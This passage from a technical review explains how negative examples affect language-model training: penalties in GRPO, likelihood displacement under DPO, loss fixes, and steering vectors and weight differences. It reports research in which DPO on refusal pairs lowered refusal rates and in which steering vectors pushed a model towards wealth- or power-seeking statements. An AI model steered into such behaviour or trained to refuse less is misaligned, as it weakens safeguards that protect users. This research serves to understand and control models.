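Zhu and colleagues then kept both rewards and penalties but cut the weight of the rewards to a tenth. With this change, the 7B model matched PPO's Pass@1 on MATH, at 76.6%, and kept Pass@256 at 96.7%. The result supports making penalties stronger relative to rewards, but it doesn't show that good examples are useless.

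### Why penalties kept the answers varied

In theory, the two halves have the same objective. One maximises the probability of a correct answer and the other minimises the probability of a wrong one, and these probabilities add up to one. If training could average over every possible answer, their gradients would be identical. The difference must therefore come from how training approximates that average, with eight answers per problem and several updates on each batch.

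When training penalises a wrong answer, the other answers gain probability in proportion to what they already had. Rewarding a correct answer lowers the probability of all the others, including correct solutions that the model happened not to write, so over many batches probability concentrates on the first solutions found. Zhu and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many options. It fell quickly under rewards alone and stayed near the base model's level under penalties alone.

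This seems to contradict the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports the opposite pattern in a toy model with 16 tokens, where positive examples alone flattened the predictions and adding an equal number of negative ones made them more peaked. But the thesis drew its examples uniformly at random, so most were tokens to which the model gave low probability. Positive examples raised the probability of these tokens, while negative examples shifted probability towards the most likely ones. Zhu and colleagues used *on-policy* examples, which are answers that the current model has just written. Most of these already have a high probability, so rewards sharpen existing peaks and penalties lower the peaks at wrong answers.

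On-policy penalties also stop without a special loss function. Once a model stops giving a wrong answer, that answer is absent from the samples, so it isn't penalized. In Zhu and colleagues' gradient, the push on a wrong token's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is gradient ascent's push multiplied by p, so it approaches zero as p does.

### Wrong answers that contain correct steps

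Penalties can do harm even with on-policy sampling. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model for each maths problem and measured the change in log-probability of the correct answers. The log-probability barely rose for many problems and fell for some, which they call *lazy likelihood displacement*. It usually rose much more when they removed the penalties.

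They attribute it to GRPO penalising every token in a wrong answer equally. In one example, a model must count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but drops 29 when it combines the two lists, so it gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list along with the mistake. In their analysis, penalising a token does more damage when the model's hidden state at that point resembles its hidden states in the correct answers.

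Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five maths benchmarks when trained with rewards only, compared with 41.1% with full GRPO, which uses both rewards and penalties. Removing or reducing the penalty on only the most damaging tokens raised the average to 41.9%. One extra AIME problem accounts for most of that gain over full GRPO, but the same change also improved three other models by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

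The problem can be much worse when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct answers stagnated, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while rewards were still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as the search for a correct answer, so training was penalizing good searches. The text returned by the search engine also made the model less confident in its next words, which strengthened the penalties further.

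Entropy rose before this collapse, so the simple form of the squeezing effect, where probability gathers on one output, does not explain it. The researchers stopped the collapse by adding a loss that applies only when an answer's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were a relative 45% higher than with plain GRPO for a 3B model and 37% higher for a 7B model.

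### What changes with a fixed set of harmful texts

Negative-only training in mathematics had three advantages: the examples came from the current model, a program marked each new mistake, and the model already had good alternatives. Training on a fixed set of harmful texts lacks the first two, and whether it has the third depends on the model.

People or other models wrote many of the texts in such a set, and squeezing is strongest when the model being trained assigns them very low probability, as it may. Answers that users reported from the same model are on-policy at first, but after enough updates the model would no longer write them, even though they are still in the training data.

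The lack of a checker may matter even more. In the maths experiments, if probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the model soon writes the new one, the program marks it wrong and the next update lowers its probability. With a fixed training set, nobody labels the replacement, so the harmful runner-up that rose to 99% in the earlier example would never enter the training data. A developer could restore this feedback by sampling new answers and scoring them with a harm classifier, but would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, because harmful requests have no answer key.

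Before it was trained with penalties, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so penalizing wrong answers could make correct ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge. A chat model that already refuses many harmful requests may also have a good alternative to fall back on, but a model fresh from pretraining may have no refusal that is likely enough to serve as one.

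Ren and Sutherland tried to make training on fixed data more like training on on-policy data. They first trained the model on both the good and the bad answers, so that the bad ones became likely, and then ran DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than those from the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. With harmful texts, this method would first teach the model to write them. The thesis notes this danger and suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

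### How tightly the reference model must hold

A developer can also give the model an alternative to the bad outputs by keeping it close to its reference model. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) works out how close it has to stay. The method learns from *unpaired feedback*, in which each answer is labeled good or bad and doesn't have to be paired with another answer to the same prompt.

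The derivation starts from the answers that the reference model would give and deletes the bad ones. What remains is the target. Fitting a model to the target is equivalent to fitting it to all the reference answers and then subtracting the part that came from the bad ones. The first part becomes a KL penalty for leaving the reference model, and the second is gradient ascent on the bad answers:

loss = average of log π(y) over bad answers + β × KL(reference ‖ model)

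Here π(y) is the model's probability of answer y. If a share b of the reference model's answers to a prompt is bad, the derivation sets β to 1/b, so β is 2 when half the answers are bad and 10 when one in ten is. With a smaller β, the loss again has no lower bound, and training can diverge as it does under plain gradient ascent.

In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used one β for all prompts. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, learning from bad actions alone required a β above 1.0, and they used 2.0. Without the KL term, training on bad actions alone could collapse quickly. Learning from good actions alone worked at any β they tried, including zero. With both kinds, β had to be above 0.5 for the best results on every task. They saw a similar pattern when they trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on its own answers as ranked by a reward model. Bad answers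 alone were enough if β was high, but learning was faster with both kinds.

A robot-stacking test shows how much negative labels can add when the rest of the data shows the model what to do instead. A model that simply imitated 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them poor, averaged a reward of 24. The first 40,000 episodes had labels marking good and bad actions. Training only on the good actions in these episodes raised the average to 27. Imitating everything while penalising the bad actions raised it to 77, and adding the good labels brought it to 93. The researchers built the dataset to make the effect large, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect with other data.

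The formula for β assumes that the bad answers are sampled from the reference model. If a harmful text comes from elsewhere and the reference model would almost never write it, the KL penalty barely changes as the text's probability falls further. The penalty still limits changes to the model's other behaviour, but it can't stop training from continuing to lower that text's probability.

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained a model using human labels only for bad answers, with about 14,000 harmful examples. They argue that minimising the probability of such answers alone makes a model useless, which they call catastrophic unlearning. They also distrust the preferred answers in safety datasets, because some of these are themselves toxic. Their method therefore has the model write several of its own answers to each prompt, with instructions to behave morally, and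 uses a loss that trains it to favour these over the harmful one.

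## What does a pair add, and why can the good answer still become less likely?

Pairing a bad answer with a good one gives training an output to make more likely, which a purely negative objective lacks. But as the first section showed, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss depends only on how much more likely the good answer is than the bad one, so the loss can fall even as both become less likely. Whether the good answer becomes more or less likely depends largely on how similar the model's hidden states are for the two answers.

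### Where the DPO loss comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a reinforcement learning problem: find the model whose answers earn the highest average reward, minus β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. For an answer y with reward r(y), the solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the model's probability of the answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

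r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

They then assumed that people prefer the good answer y⁺ to the bad answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), a standard model of choice known as Bradley-Terry. Both answers have the same Z, so it cancels. Fitting the recorded preferences then gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

The cancellation saves compute because DPO can train without a separate reward model. It also removes Z, the only term that involved answers outside the pair.

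Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from a weaker problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. The reference model therefore constrains training less than the original problem suggests. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as both answers in the pair, the best solutions to the weaker problem give each of the two at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability.

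### Two halves with one weight

The gradient of the DPO loss is

−w × (gradient of log π(y⁺) − gradient of log π(y⁻)), with w = βσ(−βG)

where G is how much the log-probability gap between the two answers has grown since training began. A training step therefore pushes the good answer up and the bad one down, with the same weight w on both. The weight is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the gap grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate.

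In both outcomes of the first section's example, the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer grew by 40. With β = 0.1, that growth cuts the pair's weight to about 4% of its starting value, so training on the pair nearly stops, even if the refusal has become less likely.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the good answer from the DPO loss, so nothing pushes the good answer up. This also changes when the downward push on the bad answer ends. NPO's weight on that push depends only on the bad answer, while DPO's shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows. Under DPO, the push therefore ends sooner if the good answer becomes more likely and later if it becomes less likely.

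### How both answers can fall

The average log-probability of the good answers can fall even when preference training succeeds. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out when a single DPO step causes it. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the good and bad answers' log-probabilities. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

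good answer: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

bad answer: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the weight changes that raise the probability of one answer also raise that of the other. If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the good answer becomes less likely. The bad answer's log-probability then falls further, because the good answer's log-probability minus the bad answer's changes by ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. When Jian and colleagues tracked a pair in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the good answer's probability rose slowly at first and then fell, as ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ changed from positive to negative.

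For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the good token can't lose probability if the hidden state stays fixed and only the output matrix changes. In that case, the DPO gradient raises the good token's logit, lowers the bad token's by the same amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. The good token can therefore become less likely only if the hidden state changes. The squeezing effect from the previous section, in which a push against the bad answer can move probability to whatever was already most likely, isn't enough to explain the drop here.

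An invented example shows how. The output matrix has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row, or output vector, with the hidden state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". With the vectors below, that direction is (1, 0). A step of 0.5 has these effects:

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
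|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (good) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| Never (bad) | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | 10% | 5% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (2, 0) | +1.0 | 5% | 20% |

Both "No" and "Never" point away from "Yes" along the first coordinate, and "Never" points further away, so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". The loss still improves, because "No" is now 14 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. After a second step of the same size, "Yes" is the most likely token, at 53%.

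"Yes" had been the least likely of the three answers, so the squeezing effect alone does not explain its rise. The result depends on which answers are contrasted. If training instead prefers "No" over "Yes", the direction is (−3, 1), and a step of 0.1 raises "Never" from 10% to 13% and cuts "Yes" to 2%. "No" falls by less than a percentage point, but the displacement is benign.

The example leaves out that the output vectors change at the same time, which makes the good token more likely. In Razin and colleagues' formula, this upward effect grows with the squared length of the hidden state. The good token becomes less likely only if the downward effect in the example is stronger.

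### One prompt, one token

Razin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

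| Model | Training preference | Preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
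| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Some of this displacement is harmless because it only moves probability between tokens for the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and the versions with a space in front. But when the two trained tokens had similar meanings, probability also went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, another paired loss. Earlier work had attributed the displacement to large datasets, long answers or the fine-tuning stage, but none of these is necessary for it to occur.

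For longer answers, nobody has a good general account of where the probability goes. Jian and colleagues argue that it goes mainly to the answer that was already most likely. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the answer that had been most likely before training also gained probability, although it was in neither group. In mathematics, almost any shift of probability away from a correct answer does damage, because so few answers are right.

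### Training to refuse, and refusing less

A safety experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

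After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The pairs caused the problem. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, as with "Never" and "No". Sampling answers from the current model helped in the mathematics experiments of the previous section, but here it produced many pairs with no useful contrast. When Razin and colleagues applied the same loss to a different set of answers to the same benchmark, written by various models and labelled by people, the good answers became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

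### Finding the harmful pairs

To find such pairs before training, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the good answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the bad answer. A higher score means the answers are more similar and the good answer's probability is more likely to fall. The formula resembles Jian and colleagues' condition with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. In the full theory, each pair of hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive, so the score sets them all to one. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

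The score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences between chat answers, by score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The good answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only their final hidden states predicted displacement.

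The raw score is biased by length because nearly all hidden states have positive inner products with each other, so a long bad answer raises the score even when its content is different. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore divided each sum of hidden states by its answer's length, then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when more pairs were kept.

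They also tried the usual remedy of adding a supervised term that trains directly on the good answer. This term adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the change in the good answer's log-probability, where λ is the term's weight, so its direct effect is always to raise it. It prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised them more, likely because the supervised term protects one particular refusal while the DPO loss continues to penalise another. Filtering removes most pairs with two refusals, because pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tend to score higher than pairs with one of each. However, it leaves at least 85% of the data unused.

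### Changing the loss instead

A developer who wants to keep all the data can reduce the weight on the bad answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the bad answer's term in the DPO loss by a number f slightly below 1. In the paper's single-step analysis, this changes the good answer's log-probability, compared with DPO, by (1 − f) times a quantity with the same sign as g⁺·g⁻. This quantity was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The drawback of the method is a smaller gap between the good and bad answers.

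The pairs in UltraFeedback are often very similar. Yang and colleagues quote one in which the good and bad answers are both just "Female." Under DPO, the pushes on two identical answers cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With f below 1, a small upward push remains. With f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

Llama 3 8B's perplexity on the good answers in the test set was 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, which correspond to average probabilities of about 22% and 5% per token. The method is designed to raise this probability, so the result shows that it works as intended but is little evidence of the quality of the model's own answers. The evidence of improvement on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, is weaker. Yang and colleagues tried sixteen settings, some with f changing during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama 3 8B and three did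 on Qwen 2 7B. The largest gains over DPO were from 6.51 to 6.74 on Llama and from 6.88 to 7.04 on Qwen, and both models scored worse than DPO with f = 0.5.

Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence belongs to a family called the *f-divergences*, which apply a function f to the ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y) and average the result over the reference model's answers. (This f is unrelated to the multiplier in DPO-Shift.) For KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, the 37% mentioned above. They proved that a function whose lowest point is below t = 1 permits this kind of displacement, so a function that resists it must have its lowest point at 1 or above. They did not prove that this condition is sufficient.

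Their choice, f(t) = (log t)²/2, has its minimum at t = 1. It is not convex, although earlier work had assumed that a usable function must be. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each β log t in the DPO loss with β(log t)/t. If the good answer falls to a tenth of its original probability, its term becomes ten times as negative as under DPO, which strongly favours raising it again. The term peaks at t = e, so the loss doesn't reward making the good answer more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was, which in a 100-token answer is an average rise of 1% per token.

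SquaredPO also lowers the loss with a much smaller change in the answers' probabilities. With β = 0.01, as in the experiments, DPO cuts the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.31 once the log-probability gap between the good and bad answers has grown by 100. SquaredPO reaches 0.31 when the bad answer has fallen to about a thirtieth of its original probability, even if the good answer's probability hasn't changed.

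Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using either DPO or SquaredPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved on the original model. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost equally on general chat benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned SquaredPO's settings, so it may be capable of better results.

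SquaredPO reduced displacement without eliminating it. Of the good answers that DPO made less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% fell again in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. This suggests that good answers that fall early in plain DPO training are unlikely to recover later, at least in this setting.

### Which half shapes the final model?

Log-probabilities show the combined effect of the two halves. To measure each half's effect separately, Wang and colleagues, whose split of the DPO loss appeared in the first section, developed *endpoint probing*. They train a model to the end and record its answers (the endpoints) to prompts kept out of training. Then, at checkpoints saved during training, they measure whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards those answers or away from them.

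The score at a checkpoint is the inner product of two gradients:

δ = (gradient of the prediction loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the training loss)

A positive δ means that a small step on the training loss would make the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the scores of the positive and negative halves add up to the score of the whole loss. δ leaves out the higher-order effects of an actual training step. Wang and colleagues found a nearly perfect correlation between δ and the real effect of one gradient step, both for DPO and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method from the previous section. But they tested plain gradient steps, whereas the training runs used the AdamW optimiser, so a score close to zero could have the wrong sign.

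The table shows the direction in which each half pushed, relative to the final answers.

| Training | Positive half | Negative half | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards | Towards |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Towards | No clear effect | Towards |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | Towards | Away | Towards |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | Away | Towards | Towards |
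| PPO | Towards | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | Towards | Away | Varies, usually small |

Wang and colleagues used NPO without a retain loss to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to forget part of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The score stayed positive throughout, so negative-only training moved the model in a fairly consistent direction even though nobody had specified one. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only the negative loss could have produced the final answers. In the 3B model, the two gradients also became less aligned during training.

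DPO gives a more informative result because its two halves can work against each other. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. In Pythia, the positive half accounted for most of the change on new prompts from the same dataset. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the positive half drove the change early in training while the negative half opposed it, and later the roles reversed. In Qwen, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150, and it also appeared when the endpoints were random samples instead of the model's most likely answers.

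Either half can be useful even while it pushes away from the final answers. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues removed the negative half early in training and the positive half late in training, when each had a negative score. Both changes lowered the win rate against the pre-DPO model. They conclude that each half restrains the other in turn, much as a regulariser would. The late role of the negative half might also help explain why DPO carries over to new kinds of prompt. It is unclear whether these findings hold for harmful requests or larger models, because both datasets are about helpfulness and the DPO models they probed had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

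PPO and GRPO never showed the swap. The positive half always pushed the model towards the final answers and the negative half always pushed it away. For GRPO, this held in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In PPO, both halves had substantial gradients that nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues interpret these results as the negative half keeping alternative answers available, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties preserve the variety of answers in mathematics. But pushing a model away from the final answers doesn't prove that it is searching for better ones.

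Both of these methods train on the model's own fresh answers, so Wang and colleagues tested whether that explains the difference from DPO. They ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current Qwen3-1.7B model, ranked by a reward model. The halves swapped roles again, at about the same point in training. In this one run, the pattern tracked the loss rather than the source of the data.

Wang and colleagues also used the finding to modify DPO, gradually shifting weight from the positive half to the negative half. Models trained with standard DPO beat their pre-DPO versions in 72% of comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B and 67% for Llama 3 8B. Versions trained with the gradual schedule won 84–88% and 70–78%. These win rates are not corrected for length, and judges often favour longer answers. The schedule chosen for Qwen gives all the weight to the negative half from step 200, even though removing the positive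 half at step 180 had lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO. The different result may be due to the gradual shift, to choosing the best checkpoint on separate validation prompts, or to both.

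## How do steering vectors and weight differences use good and bad examples?

Preference losses compare good and bad answers through their probabilities, while steering vectors and weight differences subtract one side from the other, which removes whatever the two have in common. A mean activation or a fine-tune built from bad examples alone keeps what those examples share with good ones, such as a topic, a format or ordinary fluent text, so moving a model away from it can also move the model away from those features.

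### Subtracting mean activations

The best-known version of difference-in-means steering is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery and colleagues. A developer starts with multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the wanted behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The procedure has four steps:

1. Append the letter of the good option to the question, run the model, and record one layer's activations at the position of the letter.
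2. Do the same with the letter of the bad option.
3. Subtract the bad recording from the good one and average the result over all the questions. This average is the steering vector v.
4. While the model generates text, add λv to the same layer's activations, where λ sets the strength.

A negative λ steers towards the bad behaviour. Developers usually choose the layer by testing. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer and chose layer 13 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and layer 21 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model.

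To see what the subtraction does, split each activation into a part c that the two texts share and a part that only one of them has:

good example: h⁺ = c + g

bad example: h⁻ = c + b

The average difference is then mean(g) − mean(b), because c cancels. The average over bad examples alone is mean(c) + mean(b), which still includes the topic, format and everything else in c.

In an invented example, all the requests are about chemistry, and three numbers in the activations stand for topic, answer length and compliance:

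| | Chemistry | Length | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over refusals | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean over harmful answers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Refusals minus harmful answers | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Harmful answers alone, subtracted | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Subtracting the mean over harmful answers mostly pushes the model away from chemistry, because compliance accounts for only 1/26 (about 4%) of that vector's squared length. It accounts for half in the difference between the harmful and good means. Real activations probably also have a large shared part, since Razin and colleagues found that nearly all hidden states have positive inner products with one another. A developer without good examples could subtract the mean over ordinary text from the harmful mean, but this still contrasts two sets of examples.

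Subtraction removes only what has the same average on both sides, so the length component survives because harmful answers are longer than refusals. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that good and bad sets often also differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format or task framing, and the vector may then encode these artifacts. CAA limits the problem by using two texts that differ by only one letter.

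A one-sided vector can also be trained instead of computed as an average. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, includes vectors trained only on good responses. Training adjusts v so that adding it at one layer lowers the ordinary prediction loss on those responses. This is the steering counterpart of supervised fine-tuning. There is little need for the vector to encode the topic, which the prompt already supplies, but it can still encode the length or format of the good responses. The study also trains vectors with a preference loss on contrasting data.

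### When the useful part cancels too

Subtraction can also remove the information that a developer needs. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it take the upper one more often. The network took the upper route 43% of the time without steering and 41% with CAA.

At the square where the routes split, the network receives the same input whichever way the agent goes next. The difference between its activations before an upward move and before a downward move is therefore zero. Activations from later squares do differ, but they mostly reflect where the agent ended up, not how it chose its route.

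Poupart and colleagues instead used the gradient of each action's log-probability with respect to the activations. This gradient shows how to change the activations to make an action more likely, and it differs between two actions even when the activations are the same. They weighted the gradients by a reward for taking the upper route, which gave a vector that raised the figure to 82%, close to the 86% from fine-tuning.

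A language model's activations at the last token of a prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the difference between them is zero. CAA avoids this by recording activations at the answer letter, but the letter may be a poor stand-in for the behaviour. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, using a question from a wealth-seeking dataset about whether to keep a buried hoard of gold secret from the authorities. They appended the letter for keeping it secret, applied the wealth-seeking vector and let a Llama 2 chat model continue. The model contradicted the choice recorded in the activations at that letter, advising against keeping the gold and recommending honesty.

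### DPO as a push in one direction

DPO doesn't have the problem of identical activations, because it compares the output vectors of two tokens. Write h for the last hidden state and e for a token's output vector. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels from the gap in log-probability:

log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = h·(e⁺ − e⁻)

The gradient of this gap with respect to h is e⁺ − e⁻ for every h. The hidden state moved in this direction in the previous section's example of "No" and "Never". This movement resembles steering, which adds a difference between two means. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) call this view of DPO "direction-specific steering" in *MetaSteer*.

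The identity is exact for a fixed pair of tokens at one position, given the same preceding text. If the good answer begins "I can't help" and the bad one begins "I would start", the contributions from "I" cancel, and the identity holds for "can't" and "would" at the next position. After that, the preceding texts differ, so the hidden states and denominators differ too, and the rest of the gap doesn't reduce to a single direction.

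The direction also varies between pairs of answers. It is the difference between the output vectors of the tokens where the two answers diverge, so a pair that splits at "Sorry" and "Sure" gives a different direction from one that splits at "can't" and "would". DPO acts like a fixed steering vector only if these directions are roughly alike across the dataset and the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Jafari and colleagues attribute that approximation to earlier work by Raina and colleagues and note that the identity alone doesn't imply it. DPO also changes weights, which can shift the hidden state differently for each prompt.

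MetaSteer uses the DPO loss to train small changes to the attention matrices, so the same trained weights shift the activations by different amounts and in different directions depending on the text. This shows that a paired loss doesn't have to produce one fixed vector. On two of three text-generation benchmarks, MetaSteer scored higher than the strongest reference method for all six models tested. The reference methods differed from it in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of a varying direction.

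### Learning a vector with a preference loss

Cao and colleagues responded to the failure with the gold by training the vector on complete responses instead of computing it from letters. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only v. For a target response y_T and an opposite response y_O, define

F(u) = log(π_u(y_T)/π(y_T)) − log(π_u(y_O)/π(y_O))

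where π_u is the model with the vector u added at one layer and π is the unsteered model, which serves as the reference. F measures how much u widens the gap in favour of the target. The loss is

BiPO loss = −log σ(dβF(dv))

At each training step, d is either 1 or −1, with equal chance. When d is 1, the loss is the DPO loss, but it trains a steering vector v instead of the model's weights. When d is −1, the method subtracts v and reverses the preference, which trains −v to make the opposite response relatively more likely.

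The gradient of this loss with respect to v is −βσ(−dβF(dv)) times the gradient of F at dv. Training starts at v = 0, where F is zero and the gradient is the same for both values of d, so the second direction adds nothing to the first step. It matters once v has grown, because the loss then penalises a vector that works well when added but badly when subtracted. In one example from Cao and colleagues, adding the vector made a model speak in favour of seeking power, and subtracting it made the model speak against it.

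Like DPO, BiPO can make both responses less likely while its loss improves. *Why Steering Works* (2026) addresses a related concern by explicitly modeling the trade-off between a preference and the usefulness of the text. It compares its approach with a BiPO-style baseline on Gemma 2 9B and reports a more balanced improvement with its own.

Researchers still use BiPO for behaviours that are hard to express as an answer letter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applied it to pairs of responses, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding one.

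### From activations to weights

A change in weights can have the same effect as a change in activations. If part of a network computes Wh, adding Δh to its input changes the output by WΔh, and adding ΔW to its weights changes the output by (ΔW)h. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the feedforward layers of current language models. For small changes, steering before the layer can reproduce every term of a weight update except the one from the layer's last weight matrix. Steering after the layer can supply that term.

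The effect of the weight change, (ΔW)h, depends on the input, whereas a fixed steering vector is the same for every input. Adila and colleagues therefore trained shifts that depend on the activations. On average, these came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. This result supports the link between weight changes and activation shifts, but it is weak evidence about a plain difference of means, which is untrained and the same for every input.

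Subtraction works on weights much as it does on activations. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ_bad the weights after fine-tuning on bad examples and θ_good the weights after fine-tuning on good ones. The one-sided method, *task-vector negation*, and the paired method are

negation: θ₀ − α(θ_bad − θ₀)

paired difference: θ₀ + η(θ_good − θ_bad)

where α and η set the strength. Fine-tuning on toxic comments, as Ilharco and colleagues did, can teach a model about their slang, length and subjects as well as their toxicity, and negation reverses all of it. In the paired difference, anything that both fine-tunes learned cancels.

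The baseline in *C-ΔΘ*, from the first section, is a paired difference. So is Fierro and Roger's contrastive weight steering (2025), which takes the difference in weights between two small fine-tunes, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between models trained on contrasting writing styles.

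### Does the second fine-tune help?

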